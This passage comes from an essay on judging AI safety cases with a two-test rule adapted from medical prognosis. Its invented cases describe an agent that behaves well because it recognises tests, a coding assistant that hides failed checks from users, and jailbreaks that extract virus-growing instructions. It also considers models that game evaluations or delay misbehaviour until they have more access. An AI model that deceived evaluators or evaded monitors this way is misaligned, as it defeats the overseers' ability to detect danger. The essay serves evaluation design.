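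*Neurological prognostication after cardiac arrest* advises doctors to maintain life support and observe for longer when a patient's prognosis is indeterminate but possibly favourable. The nearest equivalent for AI is restricted use, in which the developer knows who the users are, monitors what the system does, can withdraw it, and relies on safeguards that would work even if the system were dangerous. In a worrying case, restricted use may mean running the system only in a sealed test environment. Publishing a system's weights never counts as restricted use, because nobody can withdraw them.

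The next three cases are invented. They assume the chosen tests meet the 5% limit, because otherwise every verdict would be indeterminate.

### A clean record from a model that recognises tests

A developer wants to sell an AI agent that manages company networks. The agent does nothing harmful in 2,000 audit sessions, a probe for deception stays below its threshold, and a red team spends three weeks staging temptations without success. But internal readouts show that the agent recognised it was being tested in 60% of the audit sessions and in nearly all the staged temptations.

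The verdict is indeterminate because evaluation awareness could have produced all three results, including the probe's. Suppose each test passes 5% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones. If the tests' errors were independent, three passes would divide the odds that a system is dangerous by about 4,000. But if a fifth of dangerous systems behave well because they recognise all three tests, three passes divide those odds by only 2.6.

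The developer can repeat the audit while suppressing the agent's recognition of the test, after checking that the suppression doesn't just damage the agent. Running the probe on replays of real network sessions would also help. If the agent still behaves well, the developer can count the audit as evidence again. If it starts deleting a customer's logs, the developer has caught a dangerous system that would have passed with three favourable results.

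### Good behaviour and a worrying readout

A coding assistant does well in its audit, and red-teamers find nothing wrong. The developer then uses a tool to translate the assistant's activations from 5,000 ordinary coding sessions into words. In 14 of them, the tool's description mentions hiding a failed check from the user, although reviewers see nothing wrong in the assistant's messages.

This verdict is also indeterminate, even though the behavioural and red-team evidence both indicate that the assistant is safe. An assistant that hid its failures well would produce the same clean audit, so the developer can't use the audit to dismiss the readout.

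At least three explanations are possible, and each predicts something different. If the tool makes up such descriptions, it should produce them about as often with benign reference models. If the assistant was reading code in which a programmer had hidden a failed check, another model reading the same session should produce a similar description. If the assistant itself hid a failed check, that check should appear in the logs.

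Suppose the tool gives this kind of description in 0.3% of sessions with benign models. The developer should then expect about 15 such descriptions in 5,000 sessions, so 14 is unremarkable. Somebody should still read the 14 logs, which takes an afternoon. If they contain no hidden failures, the developer has explained the result and can give a positive verdict.

### A hole that the developer patched

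An outside red team finds four ways to make a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer trains the chatbot on the team's transcripts, and the team then tries each attack another 300 times without success. An audit and a set of internal readouts, both from before this training, were favourable.

The retest is good evidence that each of the four attacks now works less than 1% of the time. But the verdict is indeterminate, because the team's findings shaped the new version and the retest covers only attacks that the developer already knew about. The audit and readouts don't count either, since they describe the chatbot before the extra training.

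To get a positive verdict, the developer must repeat the audit and readouts and bring in a new team that hasn't seen the first team's report. It would have been better to have two teams attack the original version separately. If one had found four ways in and the other five, with two in common, a method biologists use to count wild animals would estimate a total of about ten (4 × 5 ÷ 2), three of them still unknown. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

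The developer could instead have blocked the attacks with a separate filter and left the chatbot's weights alone. Evidence about the chatbot's own inclinations would then still be valid, and the developer would need to repeat only the tests of the safeguards against misuse.

### Weighing the evidence instead

A developer who follows a fixed rule ignores useful information. The rule fully counts a test with an upper limit of 4.9% but disregards one with a limit of 5.1%. If a system passed three independent tests that each pass 20% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones, the odds that it is dangerous would be divided by 64, yet none of those tests would qualify. Bayesian weighing uses every result, changing the odds in proportion to its strength.

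Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, includes weighing of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give several measures of how strongly evidence *E* supports a claim *C*. One of them is

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

If *C* is the claim that a system is safe and *E* is a pass on a test, the pass divides the odds that the system is dangerous by the ratio in brackets. Bloomfield and Rushby also show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising given both the first piece and the truth of the claim. After a long series of successful tests, another success is expected and adds little, so they recommend looking for a different kind of evidence.

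*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Part of the argument was that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. Staff would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the system off. The paper assigned invented but fairly ordinary levels of confidence to each step and its assumptions, and overall confidence came to about 20%. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components.

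In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend that calculation for general use, because confidence falls with every claim a developer adds, even if the claim makes the argument more thorough. They keep it for chains like this one, in which every step has to succeed. When different kinds of evidence support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and code analysis leaves 10%, the two together leave 0.5%, provided they are independent.

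That condition matters more than either piece of evidence. If the developer is only 90% confident that the two are independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby put overall confidence at 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too pessimistic, since a developer who is wrong about independence still has the test evidence. Assigning 95% confidence to that case raises the overall figure to about 99%. A developer could defend either figure, but the lower one leaves 11 times as much doubt.

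Bayesian weighing therefore depends on how much error the tests share. Nobody has measured this for AI, so developers have to rely on judgement. Barrett and colleagues got theirs from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing 40 kinds of expert. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a public forecasting site. Its estimate of the chance that models scheme and get round fine-tuning was 19%, and its answers varied little over ten runs. But copies of one model share its mistakes, so their consistency is weak evidence that 19% is right.

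In a study of 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method that counts resolved doubts, so a safety case with eight of its ten doubts resolved scores 8|10. However, a developer who resolved eight trivial doubts and left doubts about scheming unresolved would get the same score as one who had resolved every important doubt.

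In Assurance 2.0, assessors look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. An unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, however high the calculated confidence. Assessors may accept a remaining doubt only after showing that its risk is negligible. The concordance rule's ban on unexplained results has much the same effect.

A fixed rule loses information, which weakens the case for it but doesn't defeat it, because developers can also weigh the evidence. Weighing is the better way to choose tests, decide how tight the restrictions should be, and hold back a system that has technically met the rule. Weighing shouldn't override an indeterminate verdict, because the developer supplies the numbers and wants to launch. Barrett and colleagues warn about this kind of motivated reasoning and recommend outside critics. They mention a missile defence system whose external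 reviewers found that it could launch by accident.

Feakins and colleagues object to fixed standards for a different reason. They think a safety case should change with the system and its context. Buhl and colleagues similarly warn that very specific commitments may not suit future systems that are still poorly understood. For this reason the rule doesn't name particular tests. A developer could still meet every condition without thinking hard about how the system might fail, so the rule can only be a minimum within a safety case.

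### Too few flawed models to measure with

To meet the 5% limit, a test has to catch at least 59 reference systems without a miss, which is more than *AuditBench* contains.

For some dangers, such as weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse, developers could plant enough flaws if they spent the money and time. But planted flaws are a poor guide to scheming, so even a perfect record on them wouldn't show that a test meets the limit for scheming. Because of this objection, developers can't use the rule to declare a system safe from scheming, though they can still use it to decide to hold the system back.

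A 5% limit is also too loose for the worst disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk *R* that allows for a mistaken safety argument:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the confidence in the argument, *R*₁ is the risk if the argument is right and *R*₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose *R*₁ is one in ten million per year, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and *R*₂ is one in a thousand. With 99% confidence, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The developer would need 99.99% confidence to bring the risk down to about twice the limit. If a tenth of candidate systems are dangerous and 64% of safe ones pass both tests, the rule guarantees only that a passing system has at most a 0.9% chance of being dangerous.

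Aircraft makers can't test for such rare failures directly either. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who are already 95% confident that software has no critical faults can treat a period without failures as good evidence for another period ten times as long. They also need confidence only in the first few aircraft and months, because those flights provide evidence for the next stage.

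AI developers can also start with restricted use and widen it gradually, but they can't start with the same confidence, which rests on a nearly complete understanding of how the aircraft software works. The method also relies on failures showing up as they happen, so it wouldn't work for a model that waits to misbehave until it has more access.

### A model can try to pass

Unlike a comatose patient, a model might study the guideline, practise for the tests and prefer one result to another. If researchers measure a test's miss rate on models that don't try to hide, they learn little about its miss rate on a model that does. Publishing the rule would make this problem worse, since the rule would probably appear in later models' training text.

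Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the details of the chosen tests out of training text and including at least one result that the model can't easily control. They can also train some of the reference models to beat the tests, and count a miss rate only if those models are about as capable as the system under test. Doctors don't need these precautions, because leftover sedatives and damaged blood samples don't adapt to the tests.

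These precautions help against a model with limited skill at hiding. If a model can fool both chosen tests, its positive verdict is worthless. A developer who can't rule this out should treat the case as indeterminate and rely on restrictions. This is the strongest objection to the medical comparison, because it undermines the positive verdict for the most capable models, where a mistake could do the most harm.

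### Almost nothing would pass

No current AI test has met the 5% limit, so today the rule would give every system the same verdict. Better tests would only partly solve this, because a test that almost never passes a dangerous system will also fail many safe ones. The doctors' rule uses far better tests and still leaves many patients without a clear prognosis.

The rule would fail as a single gate for every AI product, because a verdict that never changes doesn't help a board, and developers would be tempted to define "restricted use" so broadly that it covered millions of customers.

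The rule is more useful if restrictions are graded and each indeterminate verdict includes the condition the developer failed to meet. The network agent needs an audit with its recognition suppressed, the coding assistant needs someone to read 14 logs, and the chatbot needs a new red team.

### When the rule is worth the delay

Holding back a safe system can lead to deaths, for example if it would have helped doctors or people who defend hospital networks. Whether a second test justifies the delay depends mostly on how much harm a dangerous system would do.

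Suppose a tenth of candidate systems are dangerous, each dangerous system would kill 1,000 people if deployed, and each test passes 5% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones. Adding a second, independent test prevents an average of 6.6 deaths for every system that has passed the first. If the correlation between the tests' errors on dangerous systems is 0.5, the second test prevents about 3.3. The second test is worth the delay if the delay causes fewer deaths than the test prevents. If a dangerous system would kill one person instead of 1,000, the benefit is a thousand times smaller, and even a short delay to a useful product could do more harm than the test prevents.

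Other industries already adjust their demands to the danger. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) holds that the confidence a developer needs depends on the claim and the decision. Rushby (2017) gives the figures for DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. The most critical software has to meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with independent checking, while software at Level D, where a failure matters much less, has to meet 26, five of them with independent checking. (Independence here means that somebody other than the author does the check, which doesn't guarantee independent errors.)

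A similar scale for AI might have three levels.

| Harm if the verdict is wrong | Example | Is the rule worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Small, visible and reversible | An assistant that drafts marketing emails | No. One good test and ordinary monitoring are enough |
| Serious but recoverable | A coding agent with access to a company's systems | Yes, once developers have enough reference systems to measure the tests |
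| Catastrophic or irreversible | An agent that helps to train its successor; published weights of a model that could help build a weapon | Yes, but for now only as a reason to withhold approval |

The rule is most useful at the middle level, where the harm is large enough to justify a second test, developers can build realistic reference systems for many of the flaws, and restricted use can reveal mistakes before they spread.

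At the highest level, a positive verdict would require reference systems that nobody can make and more confidence than two tests can provide. The delay could be very long. During that time, a developer can still run the agent under tight restrictions and learn from its behaviour. But a developer can't restrict how a model is used after publishing its weights, so the rule would require the weights of a model at this level to stay private until much better evidence exists.
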